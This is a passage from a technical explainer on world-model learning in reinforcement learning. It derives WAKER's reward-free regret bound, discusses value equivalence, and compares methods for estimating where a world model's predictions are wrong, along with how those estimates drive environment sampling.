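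$$\big|\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\big].$$

Regret compares two policies in one environment, whereas the lemma compares one policy in two. To connect them, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real environment and $\hat{\pi}^*$ the best policy in the model. Inside the model, $\hat{\pi}^*$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$, so adding its advantage there to the regret can only make the total larger. After rearrangement,

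$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat{\pi}^*) \le \big[V(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}) - V(\pi^*, \hat{\mathcal{M}})\big] + \big[V(\hat{\pi}^*, \hat{\mathcal{M}}) - V(\hat{\pi}^*, \mathcal{M})\big].$$

Regret is therefore positive only if the model's value is too low for the best policy or too high for the chosen one. Suppose the best policy has value 80 in the real environment but 70 in the model, and another policy has value 60 in the real environment but 75 in the model. The second policy is then chosen because it has the higher value in the model. The regret is $80 - 60 = 20$, which is within the limit of $10 + 15 = 25$, the sum of the two errors.

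The lemma applies to each bracket, but both policies depend on the unknown reward. Rigter and colleagues therefore replace them with an exploration policy that seeks out as much error as possible:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{expl}}_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\big].$$

By definition, no other policy meets more error on average, whatever its reward. Hence

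$$\max_{\theta, R}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R}, \mathcal{P}^R_\theta) \le \max_{\theta}\,\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi^{\mathrm{expl}}_\theta, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no reward. The expectation in it is the world model error for $\theta$. The minimax world model error problem is to find the latent dynamics that minimize the largest error over all $\theta$. WAKER, the curriculum that Rigter and colleagues build on this result, sends the robot more often to environments with high estimated error.

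### Why the average is over imagined states

If the proof had instead added and subtracted $\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}\hat{V}(z')$, the bound would contain an average over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. That bound would be just as valid but much harder to use, because the robot would have to try every candidate exploration policy in the real environment to find the one that encounters the most error.

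Because the error is averaged over imagined states, Rigter and colleagues can train the exploration policy inside the model, using the error as the reward and taking no steps in the real environment. They can't compute the error itself, which is a distance to the unknown $T$, so they estimate it from the disagreement among several learned models.

The bound accounts for situations missing from the model's imagined rollouts, even though this average leaves out the errors made in them. Such situations have to begin with a transition that the model gets wrong, and the average includes the error on that transition. Suppose the model predicts firm footing on a slope where the Walker really slips. No imagined rollout includes the slide downhill, so errors about sliding don't enter the average. The step onto the slope still enters it with a large error, and the bound already allows for the worst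 that could follow that step.

Data collection doesn't have the same protection. The robot carries out the exploration policy in the real environment, and if it slips on the third step, it never reaches the uncertain spot the policy was heading for on the tenth. The slip still gives the next version of the model data to learn from.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Regret can't exceed the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is therefore informative only when the error is below $(1-\gamma)/4\gamma$, which is a very small number for the discount factors that people use:

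| Discount factor γ | Largest return | Factor 4γ/(1−γ)² | Informative below an error of | Halved factor | Informative below an error of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 0.028 | 180 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600 | 0.0025 | 19,800 | 0.0051 |

An error of 0.0025 means that the model misplaces 0.25% of the probability at an average step. If the true and predicted next states follow bell curves of equal width in one dimension, their centres are only 0.6% of a standard deviation apart. Total variation also doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the true state. If the true next state is a single point and the model predicts a different point very close to it, the error is 1, the maximum.

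The last two columns of the table depend on a correction to the proof. Rigter and colleagues use a general inequality that allows the value function to be positive or negative, but the value function is never negative when rewards are between 0 and 1. Subtracting the midpoint, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, from every value leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged and halves the largest absolute value. The effect of one wrong prediction is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its error, and every later constant is half as large. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the standard proof, which includes this step. It measures error by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so its constant looks smaller still.

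An example from Lobel and Parr's paper shows that the halved lemma can't be improved further in general. In the example, the true process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The model is the same except that at each step it has probability 0.0025 of moving to a state that gives no reward. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 80.2. The average error along imagined rollouts is 0.0020, and multiplying it by the halved factor for a single policy, 9,900, gives exactly the gap of 19.8 between the two values.

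Tiny errors can therefore cause large regret over a long horizon. If we add to the example a second option that pays 0.81 per step forever, and the model predicts it correctly, that option is worth 81 both in the model and in reality. The best policy in the model takes it and gives up the original option, which is really worth 100, so an error of a quarter of a percent per step causes a regret of 19.

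The bound is too pessimistic for larger errors. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof allows the model to misplace more probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and their bound levels off at the largest possible return. Applied to regret, it stays informative up to an error of 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. However, the error must stay below that limit at every state, whereas Rigter and colleagues need to limit only the average error. Lobel and Parr also give a linear bound for undiscounted tasks of $H$ steps. For regret, it is informative up to an error of $1/(H-1)$, which is about 0.07 for 15 steps and 0.001 for 1,000.

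Rigter and colleagues write that low error under the exploration policy ensures near-optimal policies in every environment. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing regret within 10% of the largest return would require an average error of 0.0005, even with the halved constant. A model trained on camera images seems unlikely to reach that. The bound is better read as a reason to reduce the largest error than as a guarantee about a finished model. The constant hardly matters for reducing the largest error, because it is the same for every $\theta$ and doesn't affect which environment ranks worst.

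### Low error is sufficient but not necessary

The bound only limits regret from above, so a large model error does not imply a large regret. Suppose the Walker's camera also shows a moving pattern in the background, which the encoder records and the model always predicts wrongly. The total variation error is then 1 at every step, and at γ = 0.99 the upper bound on regret is 39,600. But if the model predicts the legs and the ground correctly, its walking policy can still have zero regret.

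*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the general problem, which is that the model is trained to predict accurately while the designer wants high reward, and accurate predictions do not guarantee high reward. By 2023, there were enough proposed remedies to need a taxonomy, and Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed them in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

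*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested 48 versions of a model in a grid world, varying the noise in the coordinates that the planner relies on and the noise elsewhere. At a fixed level of coordinate noise, success stayed the same while total error varied by a factor of at least 14. Two versions whose total errors agreed to within 1% differed by 60 percentage points in success. Even coordinate noise did no harm until it exceeded about half a grid cell, because rounding removed anything smaller.

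Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in learned models. They tested four families of world models on four control tasks. For each task, they compared the predicted and actual outcomes of 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting situations. They split the error into a part common to all 300 predictions and a part that differs between them. For example, if every predicted outcome is two centimetres too far left, the error is common to all of them and may not change which action sequence looks best.

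The common part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. The opposite result was never significant in these 16 combinations, but it appeared on two tasks in a separate study with another model. So there is no fixed rule about which errors are harmless.

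Choosing between trained models by their prediction error can also go wrong. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tried to reproduce published results on a navigation task. Of the three models it compared, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. Three models is a very small sample, and they also differed in how much history they used.

These results don't contradict the bound. It guarantees low regret when the error is nearly zero under every policy, but it doesn't show which of two models with moderate errors will have lower regret. All practical models have moderate errors, so a curriculum that lowers the largest error from, say, 0.3 to 0.2 depends on regret tending to fall with error, which the proof doesn't establish.

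### Value equivalence and the case for modelling everything

If some errors don't matter, one could train the model to get only the important things right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning algorithms repeatedly compute the update

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

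where $v$ assigns a number to each state and the expectation runs over the policy's action and the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The model has to get the average of $v$ right, but it need not predict the next state correctly.

With ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Requiring the correct update for two independent policies and five independent functions can leave as many as 100 of them free, but requiring it for ten independent functions leaves none.

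In a sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that the model only has to assign the right value to every policy. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in reality. If part of the state has no influence on values, like the background pattern above, the model can predict anything for that part. So for one known reward, a model can be very inaccurate and still cause no regret.

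Training methods that exploit this need the reward while the model is learning. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on expected return. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, trains its model to predict values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual forms of such losses, including MuZero's, don't always recover the correct model and value function.

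None of these methods can run before there is a reward, which is the main argument in defence of Rigter and colleagues' approach. Value equivalence itself supports this argument. If there are finitely many states, a model that assigns the right value to every policy, for every task that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, must have the true transition probabilities, because those values determine them. Grimm and colleagues proved a similar result in 2020, showing that only the true model is value equivalent for every policy and every function. The two approaches therefore agree when nothing is known about future tasks.

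Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result in the opposite direction to the bound. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. From the agent's choices alone, an algorithm can then recover each transition probability $P$ of the environment with an error of at most

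$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 with 501. An agent with low regret on a rich enough set of goals must therefore have an accurate model, at least implicitly. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation.

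According to the same paper, this reply has limits. An agent that only needs to achieve goals in a single step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Agents with imperfect success or limited horizons can also be badly wrong about rare transitions. Five tasks for a walking robot demand far less than every sequence of 500 sub-goals, so they require a model that is more accurate than one reward would require, but not perfect.

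The maximum over all rewards ignores this middle ground. It includes a task that rewards the Walker for producing one exact arrangement of background pixels, and treats that task as being as important as walking. This would do no harm with unlimited data and a large enough network, because the model could learn the background as well. But as *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out, a network of finite size can't be accurate everywhere. Grimm and colleagues' 2020 result then implies that a network that can't represent the true model can't meet the full requirement. The designer has to accept some errors, and minimising the largest is a poor way to choose among them if it concerns the background.

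Partial knowledge of the tasks could help. A model that gives the right updates for a few functions also gives them for every weighted sum of those functions. If a designer knew that future value functions would depend only on, for example, the robot's posture and speed, they could require much less than a perfect model. But value functions depend on the dynamics as well as the reward, and the model is still learning the dynamics.

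How well task-blind models work seems to depend on the environment. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 24 reward-free exploration objectives, then trained policies inside them for particular tasks. On 25 simulated control tasks with direct readings of joint positions, many of the objectives led to policies as good as those of an agent that had the task reward all along. In Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools, the best objective reached only 51% of such an agent's performance. These experiments measured returns on individual tasks, not the worst case over a family of environments.

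The Craftax models were still useful as a starting point. After 500,000 further steps with the reward available, an agent using the best of them scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Training from scratch took about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. Rigter and colleagues suggest reward-free training followed by fine-tuning on the task as a direction for future work.

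## Estimating where the world model is wrong

Because the true dynamics $T$ are unknown, a curriculum has to estimate how far the learned dynamics $\hat{T}$ are from them. One approach is to train several models and see where their predictions differ. This needs no new experience, but it misses any mistake the models share. Comparing predictions with what actually happened catches those mistakes, but only after the robot has collected the data.

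### Ensemble disagreement

WAKER compares models. Alongside the world model, Rigter and colleagues train ten small networks on the same data, and each learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Where data are plentiful, the ten predictions should be similar. Where data are scarce, they depend more on each network's random starting weights, so they spread out. The estimated error for environment $\theta$ is the variance of the networks' mean predictions:

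$$\mathrm{Error}(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi^{\mathrm{expl}}, \hat{\mathcal{M}}_\theta)}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big\{\mathbb{E}[\hat{T}_i(\cdot \mid z,a)]\big\}_{i=1}^{10}\Big].$$

To compute the score for environment $\theta$, WAKER starts imagined rollouts of the exploration policy from episodes recorded in that environment and averages the variance along each rollout. The result is noisy, so WAKER keeps a running average for each environment and gives each new value a weight of 0.0001. The old average loses half its weight after about 6,900 new values, so the score can lag behind a model that is improving quickly. An environment needs at least one recorded episode before it can have a score.

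The variance stands in for total variation distance but behaves differently. Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, while the variance depends on the scale of the latent space. If the encoder doubled every latent coordinate, the variance would quadruple, although the predictions would be no worse. The variance of the means also ignores the shape of each predicted distribution. Suppose the Walker on a ridge slips one unit left or one unit right with equal probability, and all ten networks confidently predict that it will stay in the middle. Their means are identical and match the true mean, so the disagreement is zero, even though the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is 1, the maximum.

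Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. For a single coordinate, let $m_i$ be the prediction of network $i$, $\bar{m}$ the average prediction and $y$ the true mean. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i - y)^2 = (\bar{m} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement, and it can't exceed the networks' average squared error on the left. High disagreement therefore guarantees that the networks are wrong, but they can also be wrong when disagreement is low. If the true value is 8 and the predictions average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.01 and the average squared error is 9.01.

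The ten networks can easily make the same mistakes, because they share a design, training data and an encoder. If the robot has walked only on dry rock, all ten may predict firm footing on ice. If the encoder discards the visual difference between ice and rock, adding more networks won't help. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimates of this kind are fairly reliable in well-explored situations, where more data would add little, and much less reliable in unexplored ones, where a curriculum needs them most.

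WAKER's results suggest that the estimate is still accurate enough to be useful. Rigter and colleagues collected 200 trajectories in each of 200 random environments and compared the trained world models' predicted images with the real ones. On the worst tenth of trajectories, models trained with WAKER generally had lower errors than models trained with domain randomisation. The gap was large in Clean Up, where a robot pushes coloured blocks to goal areas, and smaller on hilly terrain. This evidence is indirect because it shows that the curriculum reduced the real error, but not how often disagreement ranked two environments in the right order.

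The measured error also depends on the policy that generates the test trajectories, so testing under undemanding behaviour can favour a model that is less useful for training task policies. When the test robot acted at random, models trained on randomly collected data tended to have lower errors than models trained on data from an exploration policy that sought out disagreement. Yet the latter were far better for training task policies. With domain randomisation, their walking policies scored 749 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 224 for the models trained on random data.

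### Comparing scores across domains

The variance has arbitrary units. WAKER therefore subtracts the mean score over all environments and divides by the standard deviation, so that only an environment's position relative to the others matters.

This wasn't enough when Rigter and colleagues trained a single world model on both Clean Up and the Walker. The disagreement scores can have different scales in the two domains, so they normalised each domain's scores separately before pooling them. For example, if three Clean Up environments score 1, 2 and 3 and three Walker terrains score 10, 20 and 30, pooling the raw scores ranks every Walker terrain above every Clean Up environment. After separate normalisation, both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

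Normalising each domain separately is the right correction if the factor of ten comes from the units. If the model really is ten times worse on the Walker, the correction removes information that a minimax curriculum needs, since the largest errors may all be in one domain. Separate normalisation can show which terrains need more data than others, but not whether the Walker needs more data than Clean Up. Rigter and colleagues leave better calibration to other research.

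Even so, the combined model did reasonably well. After eight million steps, its walking policies scored 539 in the worst tenth of runs, against 499 with domain randomisation, though scores varied by about 40 between training runs. For running, the scores were nearly equal, at 195 and 193.

The same problem could arise within one domain. The encoder need not use the same scale for flat and steep ground, and normalising over all terrains together would not correct any difference.

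### Realised prediction error

Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, do without an ensemble. (The first author also led *Imagined Autocurricula*.) Their world model generates video of the game Minecraft and has 1.3 billion parameters, so ten full copies would have 13 billion. Instead, a policy plays the real game and the program records what happens. The world model receives the first moments of the recording and the player's actions, and predicts the rest. The program then measures the distance between the predicted and real frames, in the compressed form that the model works with:

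$$\ell_{\mathrm{latent}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big\| z_t^{\mathrm{pred}} - z_t^{\mathrm{real}} \big\|_2^2}.$$

Here $n$ adjusts for the size and number of the frames. The network that compresses the frames stays fixed during training, so its units don't drift as WAKER's can.

Güzel and colleagues call this quantity "latent regret", which is misleading because it is a prediction error and involves no reward, return or best policy. The error can be large without causing any regret, as with the moving pattern behind the Walker.

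A small latent error can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the player turns the camera across a grassy plain, but the model predicts a still picture. Every predicted frame has the right colours, texture and horizon height, so comparing it with the real frame shows little error. But the model has failed to account for the player's action, and a policy trained inside it would learn that turning does nothing.

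To catch such mistakes, PROWL also measures optical flow, which assigns each pixel an arrow showing how far and in which direction it moves between two frames. An existing neural network computes the arrows for both videos, and the program averages the differences:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{flow}} = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \big\| F_{t,i}^{\mathrm{pred}} - F_{t,i}^{\mathrm{real}} \big\|_2 .$$

$N$ is the number of pairs of consecutive frames, and $P$ is the number of pixels, about 400,000. If the real grass moves 30 pixels between frames and the predicted grass doesn't move, the error is 30.

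Güzel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recording in which the player walks diagonally while turning the camera. They compare the original world model with one trained with PROWL. During the three frames with the most motion, the two models had nearly the same latent error and scores on two standard measures of image similarity, and the original model briefly scored slightly better on one of them. But the original model's flow error rose above 60 pixels, while the PROWL-trained model's stayed around 20 to 30. The image similarity scores diverged only later, as the effects of the wrong motion accumulated.

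Averages over 300 clips from three other Minecraft tasks show a similar pattern to that single trajectory. PROWL's training reduced the flow error by 13%, the latent error by 3.5% and a measure of perceptual difference by 2.7%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, and the training gave extra weight to clips with high flow error. Still, the improvement would have looked much smaller from the images alone.

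Flow has gaps of its own. If an item wrongly disappears from the player's inventory, few pixels move. PROWL therefore combines the two errors, after standardising each against a buffer of up to 256 stored trajectories, with a default weight of 0.25 on flow. (Its score also includes a term for how the error changes over time.)

Realised error can detect mistakes shared by every member of an ensemble, because it compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. But it is available only for actions already taken, so it can't help a robot choose between two actions it has never tried. The error measured from a single outcome can also be due to chance. If an animal turns left or right at random, even a perfect model will often predict the wrong turn.

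### Checking the world model against video

World Action Verifier estimates the error before the robot acts, as an ensemble does, but it uses a source of information that the world model's labelled data lack. Video of objects and people in motion is plentiful, although it rarely records which actions caused the motion. Liu and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a next state $s'$ into two parts:

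$$p(s' \mid s, a) \propto p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, s').$$

A correct prediction has to be a plausible future, and it has to be one that the action could have produced. Unlabelled video is enough to learn which futures are plausible. For the other part, Liu and colleagues train an inverse model, which takes two states and infers the action that connects them. One round of exploration then runs as follows:

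1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. The inverse model infers an action that would lead to each of them.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The program measures how far each result is from the state that the generator proposed, and the robot carries out the action with the largest mismatch.

For example, the generator might produce a state in which a cup has tipped over, and the inverse model might infer that a push near the rim would cause this. If the world model predicts that the cup will slide away upright, the push is worth trying. The world model comes last because it is usually the least reliable of the three when labelled data are scarce. If it came first, its mistakes would give the inverse model unrealistic states.

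The method depends on inverse prediction being easier than forward prediction. The world model has to predict the whole scene, while the inverse model may need only the motion of the gripper, so it learns a mask that removes everything else. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified case with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. There, the forward model's expected error is larger than the inverse model's by a factor of at least

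$$\left(\frac{d_s + d_a}{2d_z}\cdot\frac{d_s}{d_a}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\lambda\sigma_a}\right)^2\left(\frac{n - 2d_z - 1}{n - (d_s + d_a) - 1}\right).$$

The full state has $d_s$ dimensions, the action has $d_a$, and the part of the state that reveals the action has $d_z$. The number of labelled transitions is $n$. The middle factor compares the noise in the environment, $\sigma_s$, with the ambiguity in inferring the action, $\sigma_a$, after $\lambda$ converts that ambiguity into an error in the state. With 100 state dimensions, 4 action dimensions and 6 dimensions that reveal the action, the first factor is 217. The last factor is 19 with 110 transitions but only 1.1 with 1,000, so it matters mainly when data are very scarce. Real scenes aren't linear, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

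Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, such as lifting a can and poking a cube. With the smallest data budget, its prediction error was 11% to 21% lower than when data was chosen by the model's predictive uncertainty, an approach that includes ensemble disagreement. Averaged over the six tasks, the error was 23.5 with uncertainty, 21.2 with an inverse model that had no mask, and 19.5 with the full method, so most of the improvement over uncertainty was achieved without the mask.

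World Action Verifier also directly compares each method's scores with the world model's true error, a comparison that is missing for WAKER. On 100 held-out samples, its ranking was closer to the ranking by true error than the rankings from the rival scores were. The paper reports twice the sample efficiency of existing methods and a gain of about 22% in policy performance when the robot faced new objects and interactions.

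These results come from simulation, with candidates drawn from prerecorded trajectories, so they test how well the method picks useful recordings more than how well it guides a robot. The mismatch can also be misleading. If the video never shows glass breaking, the generator is unlikely to propose it. If the robot's own motion is unfamiliar, the inverse model may infer the wrong action, and the world model then gets a high error score for correctly predicting the result of that action. Each candidate must pass through all three models, so the method takes more compute than earlier ones. It also scores single actions, so a curriculum would have to average over many situations to rank whole environments. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

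### Adding prediction error to a regret estimate

Once there is a reward, prediction error can supplement the value-based regret proxies. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add it to positive value loss in the level-editing curriculum ACCEL:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}} = \mathrm{PVL} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}).$$

The second term is the average error of a small recurrent network that predicts the agent's next observation. This network is used only to score levels, and the agent never trains inside it. Cho and colleagues justify the term by splitting regret into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. Positive value loss covers only the error in the value estimate, while wrong dynamics contribute to the gap in future value.

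TRACED also includes a score called co-learnability, which measures how much training on one level lowers the estimated difficulty of others. The ablation tests each addition to ACCEL separately, on 12 unseen mazes and six unseen terrains for a two-legged walker (mean ± standard error):

| Curriculum | Mazes solved | Walker return (maximum 300) |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 49.7 ± 11.2 |
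| ACCEL with prediction error | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 77.9 ± 17.6 |
| ACCEL with co-learnability | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 62.2 ± 11.2 |
| ACCEL with both (TRACED) | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 90.0 ± 13.0 |

On these figures, prediction error alone clearly helps in the mazes. The walker's gain of 28 points has a standard error of about 21, so it is only weak evidence that prediction error helps there too.

The maze result leaves unclear how much prediction error contributes. Another table in the paper appears to repeat the same ablation by setting each weight to zero, but its results differ. In that table, the agent solves 0.50 of the mazes with prediction error but without co-learnability, about the same as with plain ACCEL, and 0.60 with co-learnability but without prediction error. The full method scores 0.70 in both tables, so the combination seems to work.

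Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 cut the solved rate to 0.07. At that weight, prediction error probably determines almost the whole ranking, so it looks like a poor replacement for a value-based score for training a policy. This isn't direct evidence against WAKER, because a level that is hard to predict may do little to improve a policy and still be exactly what a world model needs. The extra network adds only 6% to 7% to ACCEL's training time.

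In *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, Radji and Maillard (2025) object that ensemble disagreement and prediction-error bonuses are heuristics with no direct link to what optimal exploration requires. They propose measuring the smallest change to the model that would reverse its ranking of two policies. If a tiny change is enough, the model is too uncertain to determine which policy is better.

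One experiment used a small U-shaped maze and two policies, one that takes the real route and another that heads straight for a wall. An optimiser altered the model's dynamics until the second policy performed better than the first, while keeping the predictions as close to the original as it could. This took 165 steps for a model trained for 100 passes through the data and 1,506 steps for one trained for 500 passes. The changes were concentrated at the walls, which the altered model let the agent pass through.

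Unlike the pure prediction errors, this measure excludes errors that don't affect the decision. But it requires a reward and a pair of policies, so it can't guide reward-free exploration. The search finds a small change that works, though not necessarily the smallest. Radji and Maillard have not yet turned the measure into an exploration method.

### Which estimate to use

| Estimate | What it needs | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
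|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Recorded experience | Several small networks | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Latent prediction error | A real outcome | One prediction per trajectory | Wrong motion in a plausible image |
| Optical-flow error | A real outcome, on video | A flow network run on both videos | Changes that involve little motion |
| World Action Verifier | Labelled experience and unlabelled video | Three model passes per candidate | Events missing from the video, unfamiliar robot motion |
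| Value loss plus prediction error | A reward and a real outcome | One small network | Depends on the weight and on the value estimate |
| Smallest change that reverses a ranking | A reward and two policies | A long optimisation | Errors that affect other policies |

When the simulator takes little compute to run, realised error is the natural choice. The program can run a few episodes in each candidate environment and score the model's predictions before adding the episodes to the training data. If the observations are video, the score should measure motion as well as appearance. An ensemble is still useful for training the exploration policy in imagination, where there are no real outcomes to compare predictions against.

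On a physical robot, each trial takes time and may cause damage, so the program has to estimate the world model's error before it acts. Ensemble disagreement is the simplest option, and World Action Verifier is worth the extra effort if there is plenty of video of similar scenes but little labelled data. With either method, the program can check its estimates with little extra work by comparing them with the actual errors in each new episode. Large errors where disagreement was low are a sign that the networks in the ensemble are making the same mistake.

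Training several full copies of a very large model usually takes too much compute, which is a reason to use realised error instead. Another option that needs less compute is to train a few small networks on the latent states of one large model, as WAKER does with a much smaller model. Güzel and colleagues did not compare PROWL with such an ensemble, so it is unclear which would work better at that size.

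With several domains, it is safest to normalise the scores within each one and set each domain's share of the data separately. Another option, which these methods do not use, is to divide the model's realised error by the error of a trivial prediction, such as that nothing will change. If the model's error is 2 in a domain where the trivial error is 10, and 30 in a domain where the trivial error is 60, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5. The units cancel, so the ratios can be compared across domains. However, if almost nothing moves in a domain, the trivial error is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

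## Choosing the next environment to collect data in

WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness) uses error scores only to weight a random choice of the robot's next environment, so every environment in the family can still be chosen. If the robot always went to the environment with the highest score, one bad estimate could keep it there, and it would never find environments that have no score yet.

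### The WAKER loop

Rigter and colleagues keep two stores. One holds every recorded episode. The other, the error buffer, holds one score for each parameter setting $\theta$ that the robot has visited. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. With probability 0.2, the program draws $\theta$ by domain randomisation. Otherwise it draws $\theta$ from the error buffer, with odds that rise with the score.
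2. The robot follows the exploration policy in that environment for one episode.
3. The program adds the episode to the recorded data.
4. It trains the world model on samples from all the data so far.
5. It picks recorded episodes at random and starts imagined rollouts of the exploration policy from them. The ensemble disagreement along each rollout updates the score of the environment that the episode came from, and the same rollouts train the exploration policy.

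The first draw is always random, because the buffer is still empty. Draws from the buffer follow a Boltzmann distribution,

$$P(\theta_i) = \frac{\exp(x_i/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\eta)},$$

where $x_i$ is the normalised score of environment $i$ and $\eta$ is the temperature. If two scores differ by 1, the environment with the higher score is 2.7 times as likely to come up at $\eta = 1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $\eta = 0.5$.

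New environments enter the buffer only through the random draws in the first step. These draws also limit the harm from a score that is far too low, because every part of the family still gets at least a fifth of the episodes that domain randomisation would give it. The robot therefore needs at most five times as many episodes to cover any part as well as it would under domain randomisation.

The fourth step is ordinary training, in which steep terrain gets more weight only because there is now more of it in the data.

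The last step updates the scores, since practice on one hillside may have improved the predictions on others. Imagined rollouts can refresh the score of an environment that the robot left long ago, without the robot returning to it. But the program picks recorded episodes at random, so it refreshes the scores of frequently visited environments more often.

Scores can update much more slowly for some environments than for others. Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and that each of the 800 imagined rollouts in an update supplies one new value. Near the end of a Walker run, there are about 7,400 recorded episodes. With a smoothing factor of 0.9999, an old score loses half its weight after about 6,900 new values. An environment with 100 recorded episodes receives that many values in about 5,000 steps of real experience, but one with a single episode needs about half a million steps. Prioritized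 level replay has a staleness term for such cases, and WAKER has no equivalent.

WAKER uses DreamerV2 as its world model, with default settings, and adds few settings of its own. Each training run lasted six days on one graphics processor, long enough for 7.4 million steps with the Walker and 8.2 million in Clean Up, the block-pushing domain. Rigter and colleagues never tuned the probability of 0.2. They tried temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Clean Up, with two runs of five million steps for each value, and kept the one that gave the best worst-tenth result on the task of sorting blocks by colour.

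Two runs are very few for choosing the temperatures. The choice also used a task reward, so the tuning wasn't strictly reward-free, although the data collection is. However, Rigter and colleagues used the same temperatures for all other tasks and robots, so they didn't fit the sampler to the terrain experiments.

### Size of the error or speed of improvement

WAKER comes in two versions, which differ in what the error buffer stores. WAKER-M uses the magnitude of the error. The buffer holds the running average $\bar\delta_i$ of the disagreement in each environment, and the program standardises it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole buffer:

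$$x_i = \frac{\bar\delta_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

WAKER-R uses the rate at which the error falls. Every 10,000 steps, the program subtracts the new running average from the old one to get the reduction $\Delta_i$. Because the averages move slowly, it smooths the reductions a second time, keeping 0.95 of the old value, and then divides by the mean absolute value:

$$x_i = \frac{\bar\Delta_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j |\bar\Delta_j|}.$$

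The second smoothing has a half-life of about 135,000 steps. The best temperature was 1 for WAKER-M and 0.5 for WAKER-R.

The two normalisations behave differently when all environments are nearly alike. If every error is falling at about the same speed, each $x_i$ in WAKER-R is close to 1, so the draws are close to uniform. Standardising would magnify the small differences, which is why Rigter and colleagues chose the WAKER-R formula instead.

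Only WAKER-M follows directly from the regret bound, which implies that the largest error should be reduced. WAKER-R stops choosing an environment with a large error once more data no longer reduces that error. This is sensible if the error can't fall any further, but a mistake if progress has only paused. In the experiments, WAKER-M produced more robust policies than WAKER-R overall.

The two versions also produced different curricula:

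| | Walker terrain | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
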